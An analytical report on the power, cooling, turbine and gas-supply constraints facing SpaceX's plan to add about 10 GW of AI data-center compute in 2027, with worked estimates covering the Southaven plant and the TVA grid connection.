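# Power, cooling and supply constraints on SpaceX's plan for 10 to 13 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2027

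## The 2027 target and what its gigawatts measure

SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk, also builds data centers for artificial intelligence. These are large buildings full of processors, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), and the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry usually measures their size in electric power, because power is often harder to get than floor space. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX had 1.4 GW of AI computing at the end of June 2026. In August Musk said it would have close to 10 GW by the end of 2027, and in October he raised the figure to 13 GW. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) estimates that 13 GW is about as much as Google has built since 1999.

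SpaceX gained its computing business by acquiring xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, in a deal announced on 2 February 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). Its main sites are Colossus and Colossus II, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. They run on Nvidia chips, and The Decoder put the total at about 540,000, including chips that the company's stock-market filings list as still planned. SpaceX uses some of this computing for Grok and rents out much of the rest. Calcalist names Anthropic, Google and the AI company Reflection AI as customers. In the second quarter of 2026, new rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.6 billion in revenue, according to the company's transcript of its August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026). The segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than half of the company's total. Musk expects training Grok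 to use perhaps a tenth of the computing in future, so most of the planned gigawatts are meant to serve users and paying tenants.

### The target as Musk stated it

Musk gave the first public version of the target on 4 August 2026, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company. He expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW and said the total a year later might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts". Taken literally, anything above 7.5 GW would satisfy that. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), written three days later for the research firm SemiAnalysis, interpreted it as 6 to 8 GW added during 2027, which would bring a base of 2 GW to a total of 8 to 10 GW.

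Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, then asked how clearly Musk could see the permits, chips and turbines for such a buildout. Musk answered with a larger figure that measured something different, a tentative target of 20 GW of power and cooling online by the end of 2027. He did not expect SpaceX to reach it. The idea was to start projects totaling 20 GW, assume that maybe a quarter would run late, and end up with close to 15 GW "at the power plant level". On chips, Musk cited an understanding with Nvidia that SpaceX would receive a very significant share of the chipmaker's 2027 GPUs. He did not address permits.

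On the next call, held on 20 October, every number was higher or stated more firmly. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the English wording, and *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), from a Chinese finance site, gives a translation of the prepared remarks. The two calls compare as follows.

| | 4 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at end of 2026 | over 2 GW | about 3 GW, perhaps 2.5 |
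| Compute added in 2027 | no figure | 10 GW, "highly confident" |
| Compute at end of 2027 | closer to 10 GW than 5 | 13 GW, "surprised" if less |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW online by end of 2027, with about 15 GW expected | 20 GW added in 2027, difficult but not impossible |
| Outside chance | none mentioned | over 20 GW of compute, a "small possibility" |

These figures carry different levels of commitment. Musk gave the 10 GW of new compute almost as a forecast. The 20 GW of power and cooling is a plan with some margin, and he mentioned the chance of more than 20 GW of compute mainly to say that it was no longer zero. The two 20 GW figures also differ slightly. The August figure was for what would be online at the end of 2027, presumably including plant already running, while the October figure was for what SpaceX planned to add during the year.

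Musk's 13 GW is the total capacity he expects by the end of 2027, which he reached by adding 10 GW to the roughly 3 GW expected at the end of 2026. Some accounts have mistaken it for the amount SpaceX will add in 2027, which overstates the addition by about 3 GW. Musk's wording makes this mistake easy, because he said it would be a surprise if SpaceX "brought on" under 13 GW by the end of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 GW "in 2027", which can be read the same way. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) correctly gives the addition as about 10 GW.

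Cape Fear Advisors compared three published transcripts of the October call, which differ on two figures, neither about 2027. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen puts the fleet at the end of October at 2.2 GW in two transcripts and nearly 2 GW in one. The number of GPUs being installed each month is 220,000 in two and 20,000 in one. The 20,000 figure cannot be right, since that many GPUs would add only about 0.03 or 0.04 GW a month. Using the same arithmetic, Cape Fear Advisors finds "nearly 2" the more likely figure for October.

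### Nameplate compute and the record so far

All the compute figures above use SpaceX's own measure, nameplate compute, which the company defines in its quarterly report (10-Q) for the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors summarizes the definition as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period multiplied by their all-in power draw. The measure excludes cooling, power losses and the rest of the facility's load. In the third quarter, SpaceX shortened the name from "nameplate compute draw" to "nameplate compute" but listed no change in the definition.

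The figure comes from a count of chips rather than a meter reading, and it is always smaller than the power the site needs. It is not part of the audited accounts. Because no other company uses quite the same measure, it is better for tracking SpaceX from quarter to quarter than for ranking it against Google or Microsoft. It also measures electricity rather than computing, so it doesn't show that a gigawatt of new chips does considerably more work than a gigawatt of old ones.

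The count also covers "installed" GPUs, while Musk talks of compute coming "online". A GPU can be mounted in its rack and counted before there is enough power to run it at full load. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that in late September SpaceX was adding another 660,000 GPUs for the year while still building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online. A quarterly nameplate figure could therefore rise on schedule while some of the GPUs still lacked enough power.

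In the table below, the rows to September 2026 are figures SpaceX has reported, and the last two are Musk's October forecasts.

| End of | Nameplate compute | Added since previous row | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 GW | – | – |
| September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.2 GW | 0.2 GW |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.2 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.4 GW |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW |
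| December 2026 (forecast) | 2.5 to 3 GW | 0.8 to 1.3 GW | 0.8 to 1.3 GW |
| December 2027 (forecast) | 13 GW | 10 to 10.5 GW | 2.5 to 2.6 GW |

Adding 10 GW in a year means adding 2.5 GW a quarter. That is about eight times the 0.3 GW SpaceX added in the third quarter of 2026, the latest on record. The multiple is rough because SpaceX rounds its totals to a tenth of a gigawatt, so the true addition could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 GW. The required pace is about six times that of SpaceX's best quarter so far, the second of 2026.

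The plan looks less extreme when growth is measured as a multiple of the fleet's size instead of in gigawatts added. The fleet grew 3.5 times between June 2025 and June 2026, and 2.8 times between September 2025 and September 2026. Going from 3 GW to 13 GW in 2027 would be growth of 4.3 times, or 5.2 times from a start of 2.5 GW, which is faster than SpaceX has managed before. Which comparison is fairer depends on what limits the work. A company that learns as it builds, and hires and orders in proportion to its size, can keep up a growth rate for some time. But the number of turbines, transformers and pipefitters it needs depends on the gigawatts it adds, and 10 GW takes about nine times as many as the 1.1 GW that SpaceX added in the year to September 2026. The absolute figure therefore seems the better guide for a study of power and cooling.

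The last quarter of 2026 is the first real test. If SpaceX reaches 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of December, it will have added 0.8 to 1.3 GW in three months, at least double its previous best quarter. Four quarters at that rate would still add only 3.2 to 5.2 GW, a third to a half of the 2027 goal. Musk said SpaceX would carry its autumn rate of chip installation into 2027. If the first quarter then adds 1.3 GW, the other three have to average 2.9 GW each, so the target depends heavily on a second acceleration that would be visible only in the spring or summer.

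### From chips to power plants

Part of the gap between 10 GW of new compute and 20 GW of new power and cooling arises because the two figures measure different things. Nameplate compute is the power the chips draw. SpaceX has to build or buy power-plant-level capacity, which is what the generators can supply before subtracting cooling, losses and reserves. Converting between the two takes three steps, and the percentages below are assumptions for illustration, not SpaceX's figures.

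Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it also need power. Lighting, offices and control systems use a little more. If this overhead adds 15 percent, 10 GW of nameplate compute means a facility load of 11.5 GW.

Transformers, cables and power converters turn some of the electricity into heat before it reaches any equipment. If 5 percent is lost this way, the generators must supply 11.5 divided by 0.95, or about 12.1 GW.

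A site that relies on behind-the-meter generation (electricity made on or next to the site for its own use) also needs spare generators. Turbines and engines break down and need maintenance, and the site cannot draw power from the public grid when that happens. If the operator counts on only 80 percent of its generators at any one time, it has to install 12.1 divided by 0.8, or about 15.1 GW.

As a formula, with *C* for nameplate compute, *f* for cooling and other facility load as a share of *C*, *l* for the share lost on the way, and *r* for the share of generators held in reserve or out of service, the plant capacity *P* is

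*P* = *C* × (1 + *f*) ÷ [(1 − *l*) × (1 − *r*)]

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, most of all to the reserve.

| Case | *f* | *l* | *r* | Plant per GW of compute | For 10 GW added | For a 13 GW fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 3% | 10% | 1.26 GW | 12.6 GW | 16.4 GW |
| Middle | 15% | 5% | 20% | 1.51 GW | 15.1 GW | 19.7 GW |
| Heavy | 25% | 7% | 25% | 1.79 GW | 17.9 GW | 23.3 GW |

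A firm grid connection moves a site toward the light case, because the site can keep fewer spare generators. A site also moves toward the light case if its chips seldom all draw full power at once, since the nameplate figure assumes that they do. A hot climate moves a site away from the light case, because cooling takes more power and gas turbines produce less in warm air.

In the middle case, 10 GW of chips would need about 15 of the 20 GW, so the surplus is closer to 5 GW than 10.

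This holds only if Musk's 20 GW refers to power plants, and there is some doubt about that. In August Musk took a quarter off 20 GW at the "power and cooling level" to allow for delays and called the result 15 GW "at the power plant level". He made no other adjustment, which suggests that both figures refer to power plants. The October remark about a small chance of more than 20 GW of compute fits this reading badly. To get from 3 GW to 20 GW, SpaceX would have to add 17 GW of chips, which need more than 21 GW of new plant even in the light case. The remark makes more sense if 20 GW means enough power and cooling for 20 GW of chips, but that would require about 30 GW of generators in the middle case. The arithmetic below uses the power-plant reading, which is more modest and seems more likely.

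### Why SpaceX plans for more power than its chips need

The rest of the gap is deliberate. Musk said in August that SpaceX wanted far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than GPUs, because GPUs cost so much more than the "balance of system" (everything else in the data center). If one has to wait for the other, it should be the cheaper equipment. In October the argument was that power, cooling and electrical equipment now hold back AI more than chips do, and that planning 20 GW would keep them from limiting SpaceX.

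This example uses Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. It assumes that $35 billion of this pays for chips, racks and networking, and $15 billion for the buildings, generators, electrical gear and cooling. It also assumes that the chips lose their value evenly over five years and the rest over twenty. The financing cost is set at 5.9 percent a year, about the average interest rate on the bonds SpaceX sold in 2026.

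If the power is six months late, $35 billion of chips sit idle, which costs about $4.5 billion: $3.5 billion in lost value and $1.0 billion in interest. If the chips are six months late, $15 billion of plant sits idle, which costs about $0.8 billion, split about evenly between lost value and interest. The power delay therefore costs between five and six times as much as the chip delay. This ratio depends mainly on how fast the chips lose value. If they last ten years, it drops to a little over three.

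By the same numbers, keeping a spare gigawatt's worth of plant for six months costs $0.8 billion and saves $4.5 billion if it is needed. That is worth doing if the chance of needing it is above about 18 percent. Musk allows for a quarter of projects running late, which is above that threshold.

The case for the spare plant is much stronger if lost rent is counted. Musk guessed in August that Vera Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation planned for most of the 2027 buildout, might bring in $30 to $50 per watt. If that means per year, leaving a gigawatt of them without power for six months would lose $15 billion or more, and a 5 or 6 percent chance of needing the spare plant is enough to justify it. Johnsen's statement that new computing equipment pays for itself in under a year also supports the case, although Bavto (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, notes that SpaceX never said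 which costs the calculation includes.

Allowing for delays quickly uses up the surplus, though. If delays take a quarter off the 20 GW planned for 2027, the remaining 15 GW can run 9.9 GW of chips in the middle case, just short of the 10 GW of compute about which Musk was "highly confident". If a third of the power projects miss the end of the year, the rest can support 8.8 GW of new compute, and if half miss it, 6.6 GW. Even then, SpaceX would finish 2027 with 9 to 10 GW in total, enough to meet the August version of the target but more than 3 GW short of the October one.

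These figures also hold only if the chips installed in 2026 already have all the power they need. If the 1.2 GW plant that Morales describes slips into 2027, or if SpaceX has been running its existing sites without proper reserves, some of the new capacity will go to the existing chips first.

Surplus power helps only if SpaceX can wait to decide where chips go until it knows which sites are ready, because spare power in one state cannot run racks already installed in another. Idle plant is also cheap only if the chips eventually arrive. If demand for computing fell, or if Nvidia sent the GPUs elsewhere, the loss would be most of the $15 billion per gigawatt rather than six months of carrying cost.

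The more immediate difficulty is getting the equipment at all. The comparison above assumes SpaceX can order spare generators and chillers whenever the sums favor it, but *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* (Yu, 2026) describes power equipment as becoming the limiting factor. Musk has made the same point about the whole industry, telling the G20 on 1 September that AI chips would be short of at least 15 GW of power in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026). If he is right, other builders with chips but no electricity will bid for the same turbines that SpaceX wants to keep in reserve.

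## Generating the electricity

Under the middle assumptions above, 10 GW of new chips need about 15 GW of generating capacity, of which about 12 GW has to run when every chip is at full load. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company for Memphis and much of the southeastern United States, had a record peak demand of 34.6 GW as of late 2024, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). The 12 GW that SpaceX would need for the chips it plans to add in a single year is more than a third of that record. So far SpaceX has generated most of its electricity itself, by burning natural gas next to its data centers, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to rely heavily on the same method in 2027.

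### Why a builder in a hurry makes its own power

A large grid connection takes a long time because its steps must be done in order. The utility first studies whether its lines and power stations can serve the new load along with everyone else's. Then someone has to order transformers and high-voltage switchgear, which can take two years or more to arrive, and perhaps acquire land for a new line. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, told data center developers that the largest new connections there could take up to seven years.

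A customer may also have to wait for a new power station if the region is short of generation. TVA (2026) announced in August that its new budget would fund 4,120 MW of new capacity, with another 3,000 MW under evaluation. Two of the gas plants in that program have capacities of 1,100 to 1,400 MW each. One is nearly complete and the other should be finished by the end of 2027 (Egan, 2026, *U.S. TVA Board Adopts Spending Plan*). A further 1.5 GW gas plant will come online by 2032 (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). Local opposition can stop such projects. TVA canceled a 900 MW gas plant in Cheatham County, Tennessee, in July 2025 after residents objected.

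Even if TVA gave SpaceX all 4,120 MW, that would run only about 3.4 GW of chips. SpaceX would also have many competitors for the power. ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026) counts nearly 1,340 data centers planned in TVA's territory. Developers will delay or cancel some of them, but TVA cannot know in advance which ones.

A company that generates its own power avoids most of this wait. It still needs turbines, a gas pipeline and an air permit, but it can start using each turbine as soon as it is ready rather than wait for one large connection. Scientific American cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so starting sooner can be worth a lot.

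### Comparing the power sources

Most of the choices burn gas, but they differ in how much electricity they get from it. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. In a simple-cycle plant, the remaining heat escapes with the exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, which saves fuel but makes the plant larger and slower to build. Piston engines work much like truck engines but are larger. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

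The figures in the table below are approximate. Delivery times and costs are ranges for orders placed around the end of 2025, and a buyer in late 2026 probably faces the longer times and higher costs in those ranges.

| Source | Size of one unit | Share of the gas's energy turned into electricity | Delivery | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 5 to 38 MW | 29 to 34% | weeks or months from a rental fleet, a year or more if new | rented, or $1,000 to $1,500 |
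| Small permanent turbine, simple cycle | 15 to 50 MW | 31 to 38% | 1 to 3 years | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| Large turbine, combined cycle | 100 to over 400 MW | 45 to 57% | 3 to 5 years or more | $2,000 to $2,800 |
| Piston engine | 2 to 20 MW | 38 to 43% | 1 to 2 years | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 48 to 57% | months for the first tens of megawatts | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Grid connection | hundreds of megawatts | depends on the utility's plants | 2 to 7 years | lines and substations, plus the price of electricity |

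An ordinary power company would choose the combined-cycle plant, because it runs its plants for decades and fuel is its largest cost. Fuel matters much less to an AI company. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu), a gigawatt of chips would need about $470 million of gas a year with simple-cycle turbines and about $320 million with a combined-cycle plant. The difference is about $150 million, which the data center earns in five or six days at Cleanview's lower figure. A builder who can start even a week earlier with simple-cycle turbines would therefore earn more in that week than it spends on the extra gas in the first year.

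The same reasoning applies to fuel cells, which would cost about $2.6 billion more per gigawatt of chips than small permanent turbines, using the middle of each price range. In the earlier example, leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for six months cost $4.5 billion, so fuel cells would be worth the extra money if they started about three and a half months sooner. Fuel cell makers can fill a first order quickly, but they produce far fewer gigawatts a year than turbine makers do.

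The size of the units also affects how much spare capacity a site needs. A site with a load of 1.2 GW and no grid connection would need 41 turbines of about 29 MW running and perhaps five more in reserve, about 12 percent extra. With 380 MW turbines, it would need four running and a fifth in reserve, a total of 1.9 GW, or 58 percent more than the load. Large turbines are cheaper to run and take less work to install per megawatt, but if a site depends on only a few of them, its operator has to pay for much more spare capacity or get backup from the grid.

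### The Southaven plant

SpaceX's largest power plant, which supplies Colossus II, is in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site just across the state line from Memphis. In February 2026 it had 27 turbines totaling about 495 MW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. By July it had 69 turbines and more than 1.2 GW, an increase of roughly two turbines a week.

Trailer-mounted turbines made this speed possible because they arrive from the manufacturer or rental company already assembled with their generators and controls. Crews mainly have to prepare the ground, bring in gas and connect the electrical equipment. The units at Southaven average about 18 MW. They are temporary turbines, and whether they are exempt from permits is disputed.

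SpaceX is now replacing its temporary turbines with a permanent plant. Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, an average of about 29 MW each (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026). At the end of July, SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary units by July 2027, and said it was removing them as the permanent plant came online (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026).

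Forty-one larger permanent turbines replace 69 smaller temporary ones, leaving the plant with about the same capacity it had in July 2026. The permanent turbines should be more efficient and more reliable. Each set provides 1.2 GW, and counting both toward SpaceX's total power is correct only while both are in place. Under the middle assumptions, 1.2 GW of on-site generation can support about 0.8 GW of chips with proper reserves.

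That is small compared with the fleet SpaceX already had. By its own measure, SpaceX had 1.7 GW of chips at the end of September. Running them all at full load would require about 2.1 GW of generation. Southaven's temporary turbines could supply a little over 1.2 GW. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, supplied less than 160 MW to SpaceX's two campuses in the county. In 2025 the county permitted 247 MW of turbines at the first Colossus site. Together these sources come to about 1.6 GW, with no allowance for breakdowns or maintenance. SpaceX may have had other generators or contracts that this count misses. If not, some of its chips must have been idle for lack of power or running below their limit. That would fit the September report that SpaceX still needed the 1.2 GW plant to bring its systems fully online.

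### The TVA connection

On 29 November 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was connecting Colossus II to the TVA grid at 500 kilovolts (kV), and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported on 1 December that the two were officially linked. TVA said the connection should not affect electricity rates or supply in Memphis.

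The figure of almost a gigawatt comes from Musk. Voltgrid News examined the claim on the day of the post and found no statement from TVA about the connection's size. The closest record was a TVA board decision on 20 August, which TVA listed only as approval of a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without naming the customer. The Memphis Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the Colossus II and Southaven sites. New loads above 100 megawatts need the board's approval, so the wording could cover a load of nearly a gigawatt.

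The 500 kV voltage makes a large figure more believable. TVA transmits electricity mostly at 161 kV and 500 kV, and lines carry more power at higher voltage because the same power needs less current. A gigawatt takes about 3,600 amperes at 161 kV, too much for most single lines, but only about 1,150 at 500 kV. A company that wanted 100 or 200 MW would have little reason to pay for 500 kV equipment. But the line's capacity is only an upper limit on what TVA has agreed to sell, and TVA may increase the supply in stages.

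TVA has disclosed more about the terms of the deal than about how much power it will supply. MZX Tech becomes a direct customer of TVA instead of buying through the city utility, and pays TVA's new rate for data centers, which took effect on 1 October. SpaceXAI builds the transmission lines and transformers itself. WTVC (2026) reported that the new rate should raise bills by about 10 percent on average, spread over three fiscal years. New and expanding data centers above 5 MW also pay a capacity commitment charge, which, according to Alabama Daily News, covers the cost of extra capacity not included in the basic rate. A 10 percent rise in the price of electricity is unlikely to change SpaceX's plans, because the added cost is small compared with the revenue from the chips.

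It is less clear whether TVA can interrupt the supply. When TVA agreed in 2024 to supply the first Memphis site, it required xAI to reduce its load during peak demand. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cited a person familiar with the company's thinking who said xAI planned to be "fully interruptible", meaning it would stop drawing power if the grid came under stress. Neither Musk's post nor TVA's August announcement includes such a condition for Colossus II.

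An interruptible supply would suit SpaceX fairly well because it has a power plant next door. On a very cold morning, it could switch from the grid to its own turbines and keep its chips running. But it would have to keep those turbines, and could not count the full gigawatt as added capacity. If the supply is firm, a gigawatt from TVA would be equivalent to about 1.25 GW of on-site turbines and would run about 0.8 GW of chips.

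The TVA link (at Musk's figure), the permanent Southaven plant, the city supply and the turbines permitted at the first site total about 2.6 GW. That is enough to run about 2.1 GW of chips at full load, with no reserve. Musk expects 2.5 to 3 GW of chips at the end of 2026. If nearly all of them are around Memphis, SpaceX will need to keep many of the temporary turbines running alongside the new sources or find more power elsewhere. The 10 GW it wants to add in 2027 would require further power on top of that.

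The speed of the TVA connection is some evidence against the usual view that the grid is too slow. Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*, reported the request for direct supply in August. The link was in place about three and a half months after the board's vote, though SpaceX probably planned it and ordered the transformers much earlier. Even so, it suggests that a customer who builds its own equipment can connect quickly where a strong line and some spare generation already exist. A gigawatt is about 3 percent of TVA's peak demand in 2024. To get 10 GW of chips onto the grid, SpaceX would need about a dozen such connections in a year, most of them with other utilities.

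SpaceX is pursuing at least one much larger grid connection, for a 6 GW data center in Cochise County, Arizona. It has said it would pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades there, or about $600 per kilowatt. That is cheaper than buying turbines, although SpaceX would still have to pay for the electricity. Upgrades of that size could also easily take more than a year.

### Turbines and gas for ten gigawatts

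The table estimates how many turbines SpaceX needs, using two realistic unit sizes from Southaven and a large 380 MW turbine. The temporary units at Southaven averaged 18 MW in February 2026, and the permanent ones average 29 MW. The first column covers only 10 GW of generators, the middle one allows for cooling, losses and reserves, and the last covers all 20 GW of power that Musk described.

| Average size of turbine | For 10 GW of plant | For 10 GW of chips (15.1 GW of plant) | For 20 GW of plant |
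|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MW | about 550 | about 820 | about 1,090 |
| 29 MW | about 340 | about 520 | about 680 |
| 380 MW | 27 | 40 | 53 |

If SpaceX relied on units like the temporary ones at Southaven, it would have to start about 16 a week throughout 2027, compared with about two a week there. With 29 MW turbines, it would need to start ten a week. Reaching 15.1 GW would take nearly 13 plants the size of Southaven, or more than one a month. This would be much more manageable if SpaceX had crews working at ten sites at once, because each site would then need only slightly more than Southaven's capacity by the end of the year. The main difficulty would then be finding the sites and the machines.

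To estimate the gas, one needs the heat rate, which is the amount of fuel energy a generator uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. The US Energy Information Administration puts the average for American simple-cycle turbines at about 11,000 Btu. Piston engines average about 8,900 and combined-cycle plants about 7,600. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu. The daily volume is then

gas per day = output in kilowatts × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ 1,037

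For 10 GW of output from simple-cycle turbines, this gives 10,000,000 × 24 × 11,000 ÷ 1,037, or about 2.5 billion cubic feet a day. Idle reserve generators burn no gas, so running 10 GW of chips at full load requires gas for 12.1 GW of output, not for the full 15.1 GW of installed capacity.

| Type of plant | Gas for 10 GW of output | Gas for 10 GW of chips (12.1 GW of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbines | 2.5 billion cubic feet a day | 3.1 billion |
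| Piston engines | 2.1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Combined-cycle turbines | 1.8 billion | 2.1 billion |

The turbine figures may be somewhat high, because the average includes old machines and new ones use perhaps 10 or 15 percent less fuel. The figures are also based on chips running at full power all day.

The United States uses about 90 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so 3.1 billion would be between 3 and 4 percent of the total. The country produces enough gas to meet that demand, but getting it where it is needed is harder. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, a large line from West Virginia to Virginia that opened in 2024, can carry 2 billion cubic feet a day. SpaceX's new chips would need more than one and a half times that amount, though spread over several regions.

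A plant the size of Southaven would burn about 0.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output. Many large pipelines could supply that if they had spare capacity where the plant connects, but other customers have often reserved that capacity years ahead. Utilities that heat homes usually hold firm contracts, which entitle them to delivery on the coldest days. A new customer without a firm contract may lose its gas on the same days that the electric grid is short of power. A severe cold spell could therefore cut off both an interruptible grid connection and the gas turbines backing it up.

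Adding pipeline capacity requires new pipe or more powerful compressors, and both take time, so the choice of site matters a great deal. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to search the whole country for land that combines easy permitting with access to gas, and they believe there is more than enough such land for a large expansion. A site beside a big pipeline with spare capacity may need only a short connecting line, while a site 50 miles away may not be running by the end of 2027, even if its turbines arrive on time.

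### Where the turbines could come from

The big manufacturers have few turbines left to sell to a new customer for 2027. GE Vernova, the largest American maker, said in December 2025 that it expected to finish that year with 80 GW of turbine orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. It planned to be making about 20 GW a year by the middle of 2026. SpaceX's 15.1 GW would take up three quarters of a year's production at that rate, so GE Vernova would have to put SpaceX ahead of many existing customers to supply it.

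However, buyers sometimes transfer their reservations, and other companies also make suitable machines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues track the equipment available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers of turbines, engines and fuel cells. They sell the list to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the equipment SpaceX could buy. With so many suppliers, more equipment is probably available than the order books of the three or four largest turbine makers imply. A builder who will accept engines in one place and used turbines in another has more to choose from than a utility seeking a standard design. However, a mixed fleet is more complicated to run because each site needs different spare parts and maintenance crews.

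SpaceX has already used several of these routes. In 2025 xAI formed a joint venture with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that rents out mobile turbines, to own about 900 MW of generating equipment. Solaris holds 50.1 percent and xAI holds the rest. The venture let xAI use a place in the delivery queue that Solaris had already secured. In January 2026 Musk confirmed that xAI had also bought five 380 MW turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer. These total 1.9 GW and would support about 1.25 GW of chips with a normal reserve. The two deals total 2.8 GW, less than a fifth of the capacity needed for 10 GW of new chips, and some of the Solaris equipment also serves chips that SpaceX has already installed.

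SpaceX can also move turbines between sites. It has to remove the 69 temporary units at Southaven by July 2027, and they could support about 0.8 GW of chips if it sent them all to new sites. This would help a new site start before its permanent plant was ready, but SpaceX's total capacity would stay the same. SpaceX might also have to return any rented units, and each new site would need its own gas connection and permission to run the turbines.

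In a February 2026 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe president John Collison, Musk said SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make their own turbine blades and vanes, the parts that catch or guide the hot gas. He blamed the delays mainly on these parts, which he said only three companies in the world cast.

These parts are difficult to make because they work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. A foundry pours a nickel alloy into a ceramic mold and cools it slowly, often so that each blade forms a single crystal, which resists stretching under heat. Fine channels inside the blade carry cooling air. A small flaw can destroy the turbine, so manufacturers test a new supplier's castings for a long time before accepting them.

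SpaceX has relevant experience because it casts heat-resistant alloys for its rocket engines. But rocket parts run for minutes at a time, while a power turbine runs for thousands of hours between overhauls. SpaceX would also need a turbine maker to share its designs and agree to install the blades, and that maker would still have to produce the other parts. If blades are what limits turbine output, a successful foundry could add substantial capacity in 2028 and later, but it seems unlikely to supply much of what SpaceX has to install in 2027. A foundry could help sooner by making replacement blades, which running turbines need regularly and which use some of the same casting capacity.

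### How a shortage would show

If SpaceX runs short of power, the first sign will probably be finished data centers without enough electricity to run. This could happen at a planned data center of about 660,000 square feet directly opposite the Southaven plant. Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, reported that the city approved its design on 1 September. The existing plant already has more chips to power than it can comfortably support, so the new building will need its own source. If its walls and cooling equipment are finished before any new turbines or power lines appear nearby, SpaceX will have built the data center faster than it could supply the power.

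The other sign would be temporary turbines that stay past their July 2027 deadline, which is already an extension. Charlie Hoots, a Southaven alderman who voted against the new building's design, told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". If only half of the permanent plant is running by the deadline, removing every temporary unit would leave Southaven with 0.6 GW, enough for about 0.4 GW of chips with normal reserves. SpaceX would then have to rely on the TVA connection, reduce the chips' power use or ask the state for more time.

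SpaceX might ask for more time because the permanent plant is late, or because it wants to run both sets of turbines for as long as it can, since every extra megawatt earns so much. The number of permanent units in operation would help show which. If all 41 were running and SpaceX still wanted to keep the trailers, the cause would be a wider shortage of power for its chips rather than a delay at Southaven.

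## Batteries for a load that swings

A power plant with enough capacity for every chip can still fail if the load changes faster than its turbines can adjust. AI training causes such changes because thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power use at the same moment. At Colossus II, SpaceX is installing what may become the world's largest battery system, made of Tesla Megapacks (lithium-ion batteries the size of a shipping container). Smoothing the swings takes only a tiny part of that storage, so the system is sized mostly for other jobs.

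### Why thousands of GPUs pause together

In each short step of training a model, every GPU uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model should change. The GPUs then exchange and average their results so that every copy of the model stays identical, and none can start the next step until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) uses measurements from large training jobs to show that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle power during the exchange.

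A cycle lasts from under a second to tens of seconds, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of it. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 80 percent within milliseconds. Power also falls when the GPUs stop to save their progress, when a fault halts the job and when the run ends.

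If a gigawatt of chips worked on one job and behaved the same way, the load would drop by 800 MW, which is close to the worst case. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes a milder pattern, with power staying around 60 to 70 percent of its peak and falling near idle only when the GPUs save their work. A site that runs several jobs at once also has smaller swings, because the jobs rarely pause together.

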